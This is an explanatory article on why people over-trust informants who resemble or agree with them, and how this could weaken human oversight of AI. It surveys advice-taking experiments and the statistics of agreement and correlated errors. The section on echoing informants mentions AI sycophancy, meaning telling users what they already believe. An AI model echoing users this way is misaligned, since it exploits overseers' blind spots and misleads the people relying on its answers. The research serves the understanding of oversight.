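# Misplaced trust in similar informants and its effect on AI oversight

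## What it means to trust an informant too much

People learn much of what they believe from others, and accuracy is not the only thing that determines whom they trust. They tend to give extra weight to sources that resemble them, agree with them or are familiar. Psychologists have studied advice between people for decades. The same tendency could distort AI oversight, which relies on human judgment to check AI systems and the companies that build them.

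A patient asks a health information service whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. An AI system drafts a reply, which a reviewer must accept or reject. She is not a pharmacist and has no time to ask one. The draft is clear, has the careful tone she would have used, and reaches the conclusion she was already leaning towards, so she accepts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed model is often, like her, just a person deciding whether to take its answer. But she is poorly placed to judge the draft. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that people without specialist knowledge cannot reliably tell whether an AI system's health advice is clinically appropriate.

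Nothing so far shows that the reviewer made a mistake. The draft may be right, and resemblance and agreement can sometimes be fair evidence that a source is right. But a wrong draft would have had the same careful tone.

An informant is any source whose word someone uses to form a belief, such as the AI system here, a colleague or a company elsewhere. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves as a check on an AI system or its developer, such as the reviewer, a paid rater or an outside assessor. Similarity means the traits, opinions, manner or background that an informant shares with the person judging it. Familiarity means previous exposure to the informant, whether or not the two are alike; the reviewer may have read two thousand drafts from this system and have nothing in common with it. Misplaced trust means relying on an informant more than its accuracy, relevance and independence justify.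 Independence matters because a source that makes the same mistakes as the person consulting it adds little, however often the two agree.

### Trust, reliance and liking

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief, an action or a feeling. In what follows, trust means believing that an informant is reliable, reliance means acting on what it says, and liking means feeling warmth towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead consider trust a kind of reliance, though not mere reliance, that makes the person who trusts vulnerable to betrayal.

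The narrower usage comes from research on people and machines. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and treated trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They also point out that someone may place high trust in a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice, which is close to the reviewer's case. Despite its name, "misplaced trust" refers to reliance, because acting on a bad answer causes the damage and can be observed in an experiment.

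The distinction matters because people who believe an informant is more trustworthy often do not rely on it more. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may be because the chatbot and the human advisors suggested nearly the same figure when they suggested one. The task also has no correct answer, so it cannot show whether anybody relied too much on the advice.

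People can also rely on an informant more than they trust it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The students distrusted AI but used it constantly because it was private and always available. Eight interviews are weak evidence on their own, but a survey with over 49,000 responses found a similar pattern. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that more software developers were using AI tools for the third year running, while their trust in the tools fell.

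Liking is harder to separate from trust and reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn, and gave them the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. That group later rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group it had steered correctly, and also found it less likeable. Even so, they adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Each student had felt unsure about that question, which probably made them more willing to adopt the model's answer. So trust and liking fell together, but the students still relied on the model a good deal. To learn whether liking has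 an effect of its own, an experimenter has to change how likeable an informant is while holding its accuracy fixed.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most quantitative findings on advice between people come from one experimental design. A participant, the "judge", first estimates some quantity alone, such as the number of coins in a jar. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, who may be another participant, a supposed expert or an algorithm, and gives a second estimate. Experimenters sometimes pay for accuracy.

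The first estimate is what makes the design work. If the reviewer had only said "accept", nobody could tell whether the draft had moved her or whether she would have given the same answer unaided. With both estimates in hand, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first guesses 400 coins, the advisor says 600, and the judge settles on 460. The judge's guess moved 60 coins across a gap of 200, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright.

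The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the bottom of the fraction is zero. This matters here because an informant who confirms what the judge already thought may make the judge much more confident, and the measure does not capture that change. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the averages slightly.

Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, give the usual rule for weighting advice, which is that a judge should move halfway toward it unless there is good reason to think the advisor knows clearly more or clearly less. To see why, suppose the judge's and advisor's errors are unrelated and have no consistent direction, with variances (average squared errors) J and A. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the final estimate has variance (1 − w)²J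 + w²A, which is smallest when w = J/(J + A). For two equally good guessers, the best weight is one half, which halves the variance. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight rises to 0.8; if it is double, the best weight drops to 0.2. In the coin example, if the true count were 520, the judge's final answer would be 60 coins out, whereas going halfway would have left it 20 out.

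Real judges do not know J and A, so they act on beliefs about them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model a decision maker who weights each source by its perceived precision, whatever its real precision. This makes misplaced trust measurable. For example, a judge who thinks an advisor's errors are half as large as her own, when they are actually equal, will give the advisor a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5.

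### People usually take too little advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The gap between low and neutral was not statistically reliable, so a favourable description seems to influence judges more than an unfavourable one. There were signs of publication bias, and correcting for it would lower the average.

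All three figures are below one half. *Advice taking in medical decision making* describes this underweighting, which psychologists call egocentric discounting, as one of the most consistent findings in the field. Morin and colleagues looked beyond coin-jar tasks to several other kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which people used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much. One defence of the judges is that people who believe they are better informed than a stranger are right to discount the stranger's advice. Morin and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why they should believe they are better informed about a topic on which neither has any special competence.

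The meta-analysis provides limited evidence about similarity. Bailey and colleagues could not test its effect because few of the experiments record how alike judge and advisor are. The "neutral" advisor is also often another participant, supposedly much like the judge, so the 37% figure already partly reflects advice from similar strangers. With neutral advisors, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, which overseers often face.

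People who underweight advice on average can still fully accept a particular wrong answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system makes recommendations and a person accepts or rejects them, people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that they had secretly set to be right or confidently wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who opened the chat distinguished little between good and bad advice, following over 90% of the correct advice and about 80% of the incorrect, according to Shaw's figures in PsyPost's *High trust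 in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

Wharton Executive Education reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong advice when they had both an incentive to be accurate and immediate feedback on each answer. But the reviewer may never learn which drafts were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who received no feedback came to agree with a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and with a consistently right one 38% of the time.

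### Too much compared with what?

People usually give advice too little weight, so the claim that they "overweight" similar sources can mean two things. In the relative sense, they give a similar source more weight than another source of equal quality. In the absolute sense, they give it more weight than would make their own judgment most accurate.

Suppose a judge gives a weight of 0.25 to a stranger unlike her and 0.40 to a stranger like her, and that all three are equally good at the task and make unrelated errors. The best weight for either stranger is 0.5, so she overweights the similar stranger relative to the other but underweights both in absolute terms. Removing the favouritism by lowering 0.40 to 0.25 would make her less accurate. If the similar stranger's errors were instead twice the size of her own, the best weight for that stranger would be 0.2, and 0.40 would be too high in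 both the relative and absolute senses.

Experiments on similarity mostly measure overweighting in the relative sense. They typically compare how people use advice from similar and dissimilar advisors, as Bartels and co-workers at the University of Chicago did when they studied how people use the opinions of dissimilar others. This comparison needs only two groups of advisors, but to show overweighting in the absolute sense, researchers must also know the right answers and how large each party's errors are. On matters of taste or preference, there may be no right answer. Evidence that people favour similar advisors therefore does not by itself show that they trust them too much.

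Relative overweighting is harmful, without further assumptions, when sources compete for the same attention. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who in some rounds saw advice from two AI systems at once. In those rounds, participants gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight, which would be about right if all three opinions were equally good and independent. The two AI systems shared the other two thirds, so any extra weight given to one merely because it seemed congenial would come out of the other's share.

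### Three places where overseers judge AI

Similarity could distort oversight when people rate AI outputs, rely on an AI assistant, or assess a developer. Of these, rating is the most closely tied to how AI systems are made. In a preference rating, a person sees two AI answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices, commonly train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the main system so that its answers score well with the second model. Developers and others also use the choices to rank finished systems. A rater's preference for answers that sound like her own can therefore affect people she has never met. Because raters compare two answers, favouritism in the relative sense is enough to change the result.

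Someone who uses a personalised assistant, an AI system that adapts its opinions, manner or memory to one user, is often the only person checking its answers and may have no other answer to compare them with. The absolute sense of trusting too much therefore applies, and the test is whether the user accepts more than the assistant's accuracy warrants. Assessors of an AI developer examine the company's safety claims, sometimes while working inside it, and may share its staff's training, friends and outlook. They rarely have a number to estimate or an answer key to consult. They have to decide how far to believe the developer's account of its own systems and how much to listen to critics who see things differently.

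## When similarity and agreement are good evidence, and when they mislead

An assessor may have good reason to give more weight to people who see things as she does. Their advice may be more relevant to her, and people who share her aims have less cause to mislead her. Agreement can also be evidence that an informant is accurate. But each of these reasons holds only under certain conditions, and an overseer often cannot tell whether those conditions are met.

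### Shared tastes and shared aims

The case for similar informants is strongest in matters of taste. Someone who wants to know whether she will enjoy a record does better to ask a person who has liked the same records. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2011), in *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, ran four studies in which people chose music with the help of recommendations. Participants were strongly drawn to advisors whose behaviour resembled their own, and demographic similarity also influenced their choice of advisor. People with highly discriminating taste looked for a similar advisor rather than the majority's opinion, and less discriminating people did so less.

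Even in matters of taste, a similar advisor is not always the best guide. *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) argues that a crowd's opinions can also help people predict what they will enjoy. In its model, how much the crowd helps depends on how discriminating the person is, how diverse the crowd is and how closely the crowd's preferences match the person's own.

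A like-minded colleague can help an overseer with questions of taste, such as which of two AI-written wedding speeches is more charming. But whether a herbal supplement is safe with a blood thinner does not depend on the overseer's tastes. A single AI answer often raises both kinds of question, because its tone can suit some readers and not others, while the dose it recommends is simply right or wrong.

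Shared aims matter because an informant may know the answer and still not give it. Suppose he knows the answer to a yes-or-no question. If he wants what the judge wants, he tells her the truth. Otherwise he says whatever suits him, which is true half the time. His answer is then true 95% of the time if there is a 90% chance that he shares her aims, and 75% of the time if the chance is 50%.

That helps, but it protects the judge only from lies. A friend who badly wants the patient to recover can be just as wrong about the supplement as she is. Shared background is also only a rough sign of shared aims, and swindlers can fake it. It is an even worse sign of skill. Two people's shared politics don't show whether either can read an X-ray, though people sometimes act as if they do.

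### What agreement is worth

Agreement is a more interesting kind of evidence, because it can reveal something about an informant's accuracy even to a judge who never learns the right answers. Suppose a judge and an informant answer the same yes-or-no questions. The judge is right with probability p and the informant with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and this has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So:

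agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

In the second form, the agreement rate rises with the informant's accuracy q whenever the judge is right more than half the time. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, 2p − 1 is 0.4, so each 10-point increase in the informant's accuracy raises agreement by 4 points. An informant who is right 60% of the time agrees with her on 54% of questions. At 80% accuracy, agreement is 62%, and at 100% it is 70%. She can therefore rank informants without an answer key by counting how often they agree with her.

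The count is a weak signal, though. Suppose she wants to tell the 80% informant from the 60% one and requires a gap of two standard errors. She would need about 40 questions with each informant if she learned the right answers, but about 300 if she saw only whether they agreed with her.

Whether agreement is good evidence of an informant's accuracy depends on the judge's own accuracy. On questions with two possible answers, a judge who is guessing agrees with every informant half the time, however accurate they are. If she is right less than half the time, as can happen when a wrong answer is tempting, agreement is evidence that the informant is less accurate. For example, a judge who is right on 40% of questions agrees with an infallible informant 40% of the time and with a coin toss 50% of the time.

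Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that a judge who treats the agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy will underrate good informants unless she is always right herself. She would estimate that the infallible informant above is right only 70% of the time. They suggest that judging others this way may partly explain why people generally take too little advice.

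### The informant who echoes

The formula assumes that the informant's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. To see what happens when they are related, suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 questions, and compare two informants. One is always right and answers independently of her. The other is an echo, who repeats her answer on 70 questions picked at random and gives the opposite answer on the other 30.

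| Informant | Agrees, judge right | Agrees, judge wrong | Disagrees, judge right | Disagrees, judge wrong | Informant right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Echo | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |

Both informants agree with her on 70 of the 100 questions. If she adopted the infallible informant's answers, she would go from 70 right to 100, and if she adopted the echo's, she would drop to 58. But without feedback, she sees only 70 agreements and 30 disagreements in both cases, so she cannot tell the informants apart by how often they agree with her. Asking more questions would not help, because both agree with her at the same rate.

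An informant can behave like the echo without copying anyone. Two people who trained in the same place and read the same papers may lean towards the same answers for reasons unrelated to the truth. An AI system can echo a user more directly through sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.

### Agreement weighted by confidence

The judge also knows how sure she was of each answer. Suppose she felt sure on half the questions and got 90% of those right, and felt unsure on the other half and got 50% right. Overall she is still right 70% of the time. The infallible informant agrees with her on 90% of the questions where she felt sure and 50% of those where she felt unsure. The echo agrees with her on 70% of both. She can therefore tell them apart by comparing how often each agrees with her when she felt sure and when she felt unsure.

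Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people do something like this, and called it the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. When an informant contradicts someone's view, her trust in him falls a good deal if she holds the view firmly, and less if she holds it loosely.

The heuristic can also mislead when an informant shares the judge's convictions as well as her answers. An informant who repeated a random 90% of her confident answers and a random 50% of her doubtful ones would agree with her at the same rates as the infallible informant, but he would be right only 66% of the time.

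Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments. Two boxes of dots flashed up, and participants said which held more dots and how sure they were. A virtual advisor then gave an opinion, and the participants answered again. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

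In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors' errors were unrelated to the participants' own. Some advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Participants were more influenced by the more accurate advisors, whether or not they received feedback. So people can identify better advisors without feedback, at least when the advisors are independent.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed that independence. Advisors were again right either 80% or 60% of the time, but Pescetelli and Yeung separately set how often each one agreed with the participant, also at 80% or 60%. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors who agreed more often as more competent, and did not rate the more accurate advisors above the less accurate ones. Their final answers did move slightly more towards the more accurate advisors, so they had noticed something that their ratings did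 not reflect. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but of two equally accurate advisors, the one who agreed more often still got higher ratings and had more influence. Advisors who usually agreed with a participant were more persuasive even when they disagreed.

In the third experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. They differed only in when they agreed. One tended to agree with participants when they were correct and confident, another when they were correct but unsure, and a third equally often in both cases. Without feedback, participants gave their highest ratings to the advisor who agreed with their confident answers. With feedback, they rated that advisor lowest and preferred the one who agreed when they were unsure, whose advice gave them more new information. The groups had only about 24 people each.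 The reversal between the two conditions was statistically significant, but the gap between these two advisors without feedback was not.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated a population in which half the agents leaned towards one answer and half towards the other. When the agents had little feedback and chose advisors by trust, each half mostly consulted its own members, and its bias persisted. When they had feedback or chose advisors at random, the biases faded. This is only a model, but it suggests that choosing one's informants may do more lasting harm than giving their advice the wrong weight.

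### Which advisor people choose

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) examined that choice directly in nine experiments, with data analysed from 360 people. Each participant answered questions with help from one computerised advisor and then another, and could then choose which one to hear from on each question. Some did the dots task. Others answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, with or without feedback while they got to know the advisors. The table shows how often, on average, participants chose the advisor named first in each row.

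| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

\* Not reliably different from 50%.

Without feedback, people preferred the advisor who agreed with them more. This did them little or no harm, because the two advisors were equally accurate in the dots task and the agreeing advisor was only slightly less accurate in the dates task. The preference seems to disappear with feedback, but the difference between 63% and 52% was not itself significant. The table is therefore weak evidence that feedback stops people favouring agreement, though it is much better evidence that feedback helps them identify the more accurate advisor.

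The 45% result shows how weak a signal agreement can be. Participants in the dates task were right only 59% of the time before advice. The more accurate advisor therefore agreed with them on about 55% of questions and the less accurate one on about 52%. Participants had 15 questions with each advisor, but they would have needed about 1,400 with each for this difference to reach two standard errors.

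Without feedback (the bottom row), participants on average preferred neither the accurate advisor nor the agreeing one, which surprised Jaquiery and Yeung, who had expected agreement to win. Some people always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest were spread in between. In the dots task, the agreeing advisor was almost exactly the echo described above. It repeated a random 80% of participants' answers and was right 63% of the time, while the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time. During the first part of the experiment, advice from the accurate advisor raised participants' accuracy by about 5 points, while advice from the echo lowered it by about 1. Yet when participants could choose an advisor, they picked the echo nearly half the time.

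Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that the echo may have put some people off because it agreed with them just as often when they were unsure as when they were sure. If so, the result understates the danger from an informant who shares the judge's convictions, since he would agree less often when the judge was unsure and so would not put people off in this way.

When participants got feedback, they chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time, the strongest preference in any of the nine experiments. In that version, they placed events on a timeline. The accurate advisor was off by about 4 years on average and the agreeing one by about 16, so the difference was easy to see once participants saw the correct dates.

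### Why a similar second opinion adds less

Even if the judge knows that a similar informant is as accurate as a dissimilar one, the similar informant is less useful as a second opinion when he tends to make the same mistakes as the judge.

If the errors of two estimates each have variance V and their correlation is r, the error of their average has variance (V + V + 2rV)/4, or V(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when r is 0 and reduces it by a quarter when r is 0.5. When r is 1, the variance stays the same, so the second estimate adds nothing.

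A less accurate outsider can be as useful as an accurate insider. If a judge averages her estimate with that of an equally accurate insider whose errors correlate 0.5 with hers, the error variance falls to 75% of what it was for her estimate alone. She gets the same reduction by averaging with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to hers but have twice the variance, which means his typical error is about 40% larger.

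The effect on weights is clearest when the judge hears from two advisors at once. Suppose all three are equally accurate, the similar advisor's errors correlate 0.5 with the judge's, and the dissimilar advisor's errors are uncorrelated with either of theirs. The weights that minimise the error are then two sevenths for her own estimate, two sevenths for the similar advisor and three sevenths for the dissimilar one. A judge who favours the similar advisor gives more weight to the advisor who should get less, even though she is right that he is as accurate as the other.

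Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can achieve. If N opinions are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent opinions. Ten reviewers are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers when r is 0.5, and about 5.3 when r is 0.1. No panel can be worth more than 1/r independent reviewers, so with r at 0.5 even a thousand reviewers are worth slightly less than two. An assessment signed by ten reviewers may therefore have much weaker support than it seems to.

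People do not seem to correct for this, and they make it worse by discounting the opinions furthest from their own. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (2007), Yaniv and Milyavsky offered 170 students a bonus for accurately dating historical events, then let them revise their estimates after seeing those of two, four or eight other students. The students' accuracy improved substantially, but by less than it could have, because they largely ignored the estimates furthest from their own.

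Yaniv and Milyavsky found that dropping the opinions furthest from the group's consensus improves accuracy. But the students in their study dropped the opinions furthest from their own first guess, so a student whose guess was badly off would discard the estimates that could have corrected it. And no method of averaging removes a bias that all the advisors share, such as when they all date an event ten years too late.

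### When the judge knows too little

Economics is a good subject for testing what happens when a judge has confident wrong beliefs, because most people have opinions on it but know little about it. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, in *The Expert and the Charlatan* (2020), gave 272 university students eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy. An answer counted as correct if at least 70% of a sample of academic economists had agreed on it. After answering each question, students saw the answers of two computerised advisors. In most sessions, one advisor, the Expert, had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly. The other, the Charlatan, always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in an earlier survey, which was correct for six of the eleven questions. Students knew how accurate each advisor was, but they did not see these names or know which advisor was which.

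The students then had to choose one advisor to answer all the questions for them. Among the 69 who did not know how the Charlatan picked its answers, 15% chose the Expert. Their mistake was understandable, because if both advisors had worked independently, the one who agreed with a student more often would have been more likely to be the Expert.

The other 203 students knew that the Charlatan gave the most popular answers, and that on average 63% of laypeople had chosen them. A student who is right on 47% of the questions, the average in the first group, should expect to share about 43% of her answers with the Expert and about 63% with the Charlatan. She should therefore choose the advisor she agrees with less. Only a student who is right on more than about 73% of the questions should expect to agree more with the Expert. Yet only 28% of the 203 students chose the Expert.

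The researchers then revealed the correct answers one at a time and let students switch advisors after each. After eleven rounds, only 46% of the first group and 52% of the second had the Expert as their advisor. They learned much more slowly than people did in Jaquiery and Yeung's date task, possibly because they had already committed to an advisor before getting any feedback. A simple model in which students counted each advisor's correct answers, but gave extra credit to their original choice, predicted about 84% of their decisions.

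A preregistered follow-up, *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023), tested 600 adults in England and Wales, representative of the population by age and sex. This time there were ten questions with two options each. The Expert was always correct, and the advisor who gave the popular answers was correct on four. Participants earned £3.15 for choosing the Expert and £1.05 for choosing the other advisor. In the baseline group of 200, 32.5% chose the Expert, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

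A second group of 200 also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which was usually enough to identify the Expert. Because the Expert was always correct, a participant agreed with it on exactly as many questions as she got right. If she scored five, and shared five answers with one advisor and seven with the other, the advisor with five was the Expert. Still, only 42% of this group chose the Expert. A final group got the same puzzle with a stranger's answers and score, so no participant had to admit being wrong. Only 34% of them chose the Expert, which suggests that pride was not the main problem. Many people apparently follow the rule "pick the advisor who agrees more" without checking whether it applies.

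The baseline group erred for a different reason. Its members averaged 5.2 correct answers out of ten, barely better than guessing, so an advisor's agreement with them was almost no evidence of expertise. Their confidence could also mislead them. On one question only about a fifth of them were right, yet their average confidence in their answers was above 80%. Across all three groups, 46% of participants were more confident on average in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For such people, weighting agreement by confidence favours the wrong advisor. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational person, given each baseline participant's answers and stated confidence, would have picked the Expert only 28.5% of the time. Participants in this group could therefore hardly have identified the Expert by reasoning from their own beliefs.

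Neither advisor in these experiments had anything to gain from deception, so shared aims would not have solved the problem. The participants needed either enough knowledge to make agreement informative or enough feedback to judge the advisors without relying on agreement.

An overseer is likely to lack both reliable judgment of her own and feedback on the questions where she most needs help. She turns to an informant on questions she cannot settle herself, and on those questions her agreement with him is weakest as evidence. The answers also tend to arrive late or never. A programmer can run AI-written code and see within seconds whether it passes a test. But a reviewer who approves a reply about a blood thinner may never hear what happened to the patient, and an assessor who accepts a developer's claim that a model is safe may find out that it was false only after the model has done harm.

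## Evidence that people give similar strangers extra weight

People who cannot judge an informant by his record may rely on whatever else they know about him. Three experiments have tested whether a shared trait or opinion is enough to make a stranger more persuasive. In each, participants never met the advisor and knew only what the experimenters showed them, so friendship and reputation could not influence them.

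### Cola, pets and party

In *Information Resonance*, Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp (2026) give that name to the extra weight people put on information from people similar to themselves. The economists measured it in a preregistered online experiment with Americans in May 2025. In the first stage, 250 people made 25 choices between pairs of similar options, such as two clean-water charities, two novels or two investment funds, and then answered 25 questions about themselves.

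In the second stage, another 300 people faced the same choices. Each option now came with a recommendation from someone in the first stage and one "fun fact" about that person. The two recommenders always differed on the fact. For example, a participant choosing between WaterAid and Water.org might learn that a dog person recommended the first and a cat person the second. The researchers matched facts to choices at random, and asked participants about their own traits only after they had finished choosing, so that few would guess the purpose.

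Participants chose the option recommended by the person like them 64.7% of the time (odds of 1.83 to 1), compared with the 50% expected if similarity had no effect. They would have produced the same rate by following the similar recommender on about 29% of choices and ignoring similarity on the rest.

| Kind of trait | Example | Followed the similar recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Kennedy's assassin acted alone, or with others | 71.5% |
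| Preferences | Cat person or dog person | 68.2% |
| Demographics | Married or not | 63.7% |
| Biography | Saw snow most winters growing up, or did not | 61.1% |
| Personality | Introvert or extrovert | 59.1% |

Political party had the largest effect of any single trait, at 74%, but a shared preference for Coca-Cola or Pepsi was within a percentage point of it. The figure was 68% for a shared view on whether AI will improve or worsen society, and near 60% for both gender and race. Personality ranked last only because two of its five traits (optimist or pessimist, and analytical or creative thinker) had no detectable effect. The other three averaged 67%, about the same as preferences.

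Participants seem to have had little good reason to follow the similar person. A dog person would do well to listen to another if dog people tended to like the same charities, but Malmendier and colleagues found that the traits mostly did not predict what people in the first stage chose. It is also hard to think of a reason why a Pepsi drinker would know more than a Coke drinker about real estate funds, or why only other Pepsi drinkers would believe this.

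Following the similar recommender could have led participants to a wrong answer on only ten of the 25 choices, because the other fifteen were between books or charities and had no right answer. Five of the ten asked which of two funds had done better in the previous month, and participants followed the similar recommender 66% of the time. The other five were true-or-false questions about obscure statistics, such as whether more than 70% of vegetarians had filed a tax return in the past year, and participants followed the similar recommender 62% of the time. Because of the random matching, the similar recommender was as likely to be wrong as right. A participant who would have got 60% of the true-or-false questions right alone, but who deferred to the similar recommender often enough to produce that 62%, would have got about 58% right. Deferring would not have lowered the accuracy of someone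 who was purely guessing.

The stakes were also tiny. The researchers paid out on one randomly chosen question for one participant in ten, so a correct answer worth $5 was worth 2 cents on average. With so little at stake, even a slight inclination could decide between two conflicting recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that a trivial shared trait can tip a close decision, but it doesn't show that the trait would outweigh knowledge of who is the better informant, because participants didn't have that knowledge.

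Nor does it show that people trust similar strangers too much in absolute terms, and the researchers' own mathematical model assumes that they do not. In the model, people learn from others' experience whether some new action, such as getting vaccinated, pays off. A fully rational learner would give each observed result a weight that depends only on how informative it is. The model's learner multiplies that weight by a factor

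ω = 2 − 2Φ(χd)

where d is the distance between the two people's traits, χ sets how much distance matters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. For someone exactly like the learner, d is 0 and ω is 1, so she gives that person's experience the correct weight. When χd is 1, ω falls to about 0.32. Suppose her prior belief and one new result deserve equal weight. She will then move halfway towards the result if it comes from her double, but only 24% of the way if it comes from someone at that distance. In this model her mistake is to neglect people unlike her.

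### Political allies and meaningless shapes

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) gave participants evidence about each advisor's skill, which the cola experiment had not done. American volunteers had to work out by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, for example that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four "sources", each represented by a picture of an animal. For the shapes, they also learned whether they and the source had been right.

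The sources were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two agreed on 20%. In each pair, one program was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, the level of chance. All four agreed with the participant on about half the shapes, so none could seem more skilled by agreeing with the participant about the shapes more often than the others did.

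After 20 shapes with each source, participants rated all four sources. They then judged 120 new shapes, without feedback. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to hear from, and could then change their answer. Each source was offered half the time, so participants with no preference would choose each one 25% of the time. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice with small changes, and the table gives the figure for the first sample, then the second.

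| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence with shapes (0–100) | Participant switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right 80% | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Like-minded, right 50% | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Unlike-minded, right 80% | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Unlike-minded, right 50% | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

In the first sample, participants consulted the like-minded source who was right only half the time more often than the skilled source with the opposite politics (30% against 24%). The difference was in the same direction in the second sample, but small enough to be due to chance. The competence ratings are firmer evidence, since participants in both samples rated this like-minded source as significantly better with shapes than the skilled source with the opposite politics. In the first sample, sharing a participant's politics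 raised a source's competence rating by 12 or 13 points, while being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised it by 6 or 7.

As a result, participants missed out on good advice. Five of the six possible pairs included a skilled source, so someone who chose a skilled source whenever possible would have had one on 83% of the shapes. Choosing at random would have given 50%, and the first sample chose a skilled source on 57%.

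The last column of the table is less alarming. Once participants had heard an answer, they changed their own at least as often for the skilled political opponent as for the like-minded source who answered at random. But these figures are hard to interpret because participants had chosen whom to hear from, and someone who chooses to ask a political opponent about a shape probably already thinks fairly well of him.

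There are other reasons for caution. Only 97 of the 154 people in the first sample, and 101 of 186 in the second, passed a test before the final stage that asked which sources were more similar to them, not which were more accurate. The results therefore describe people who had paid close attention to the sources' politics, and leave out those who missed it and could hardly have been swayed by it. The task was also odd because nothing about a shape made it a blap. The researchers had assigned the labels at random (in the second sample they simply told participants that they were right half the time). After 80 shapes on which their own guesses never improved, participants might reasonably have doubted that anyone could be good at the task and put the skilled sources' record down to luck. If they thought skill was impossible, they had nothing to lose by choosing the more similar source, but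 that would not explain why they rated that source as more competent.

### The same correct advice from either party

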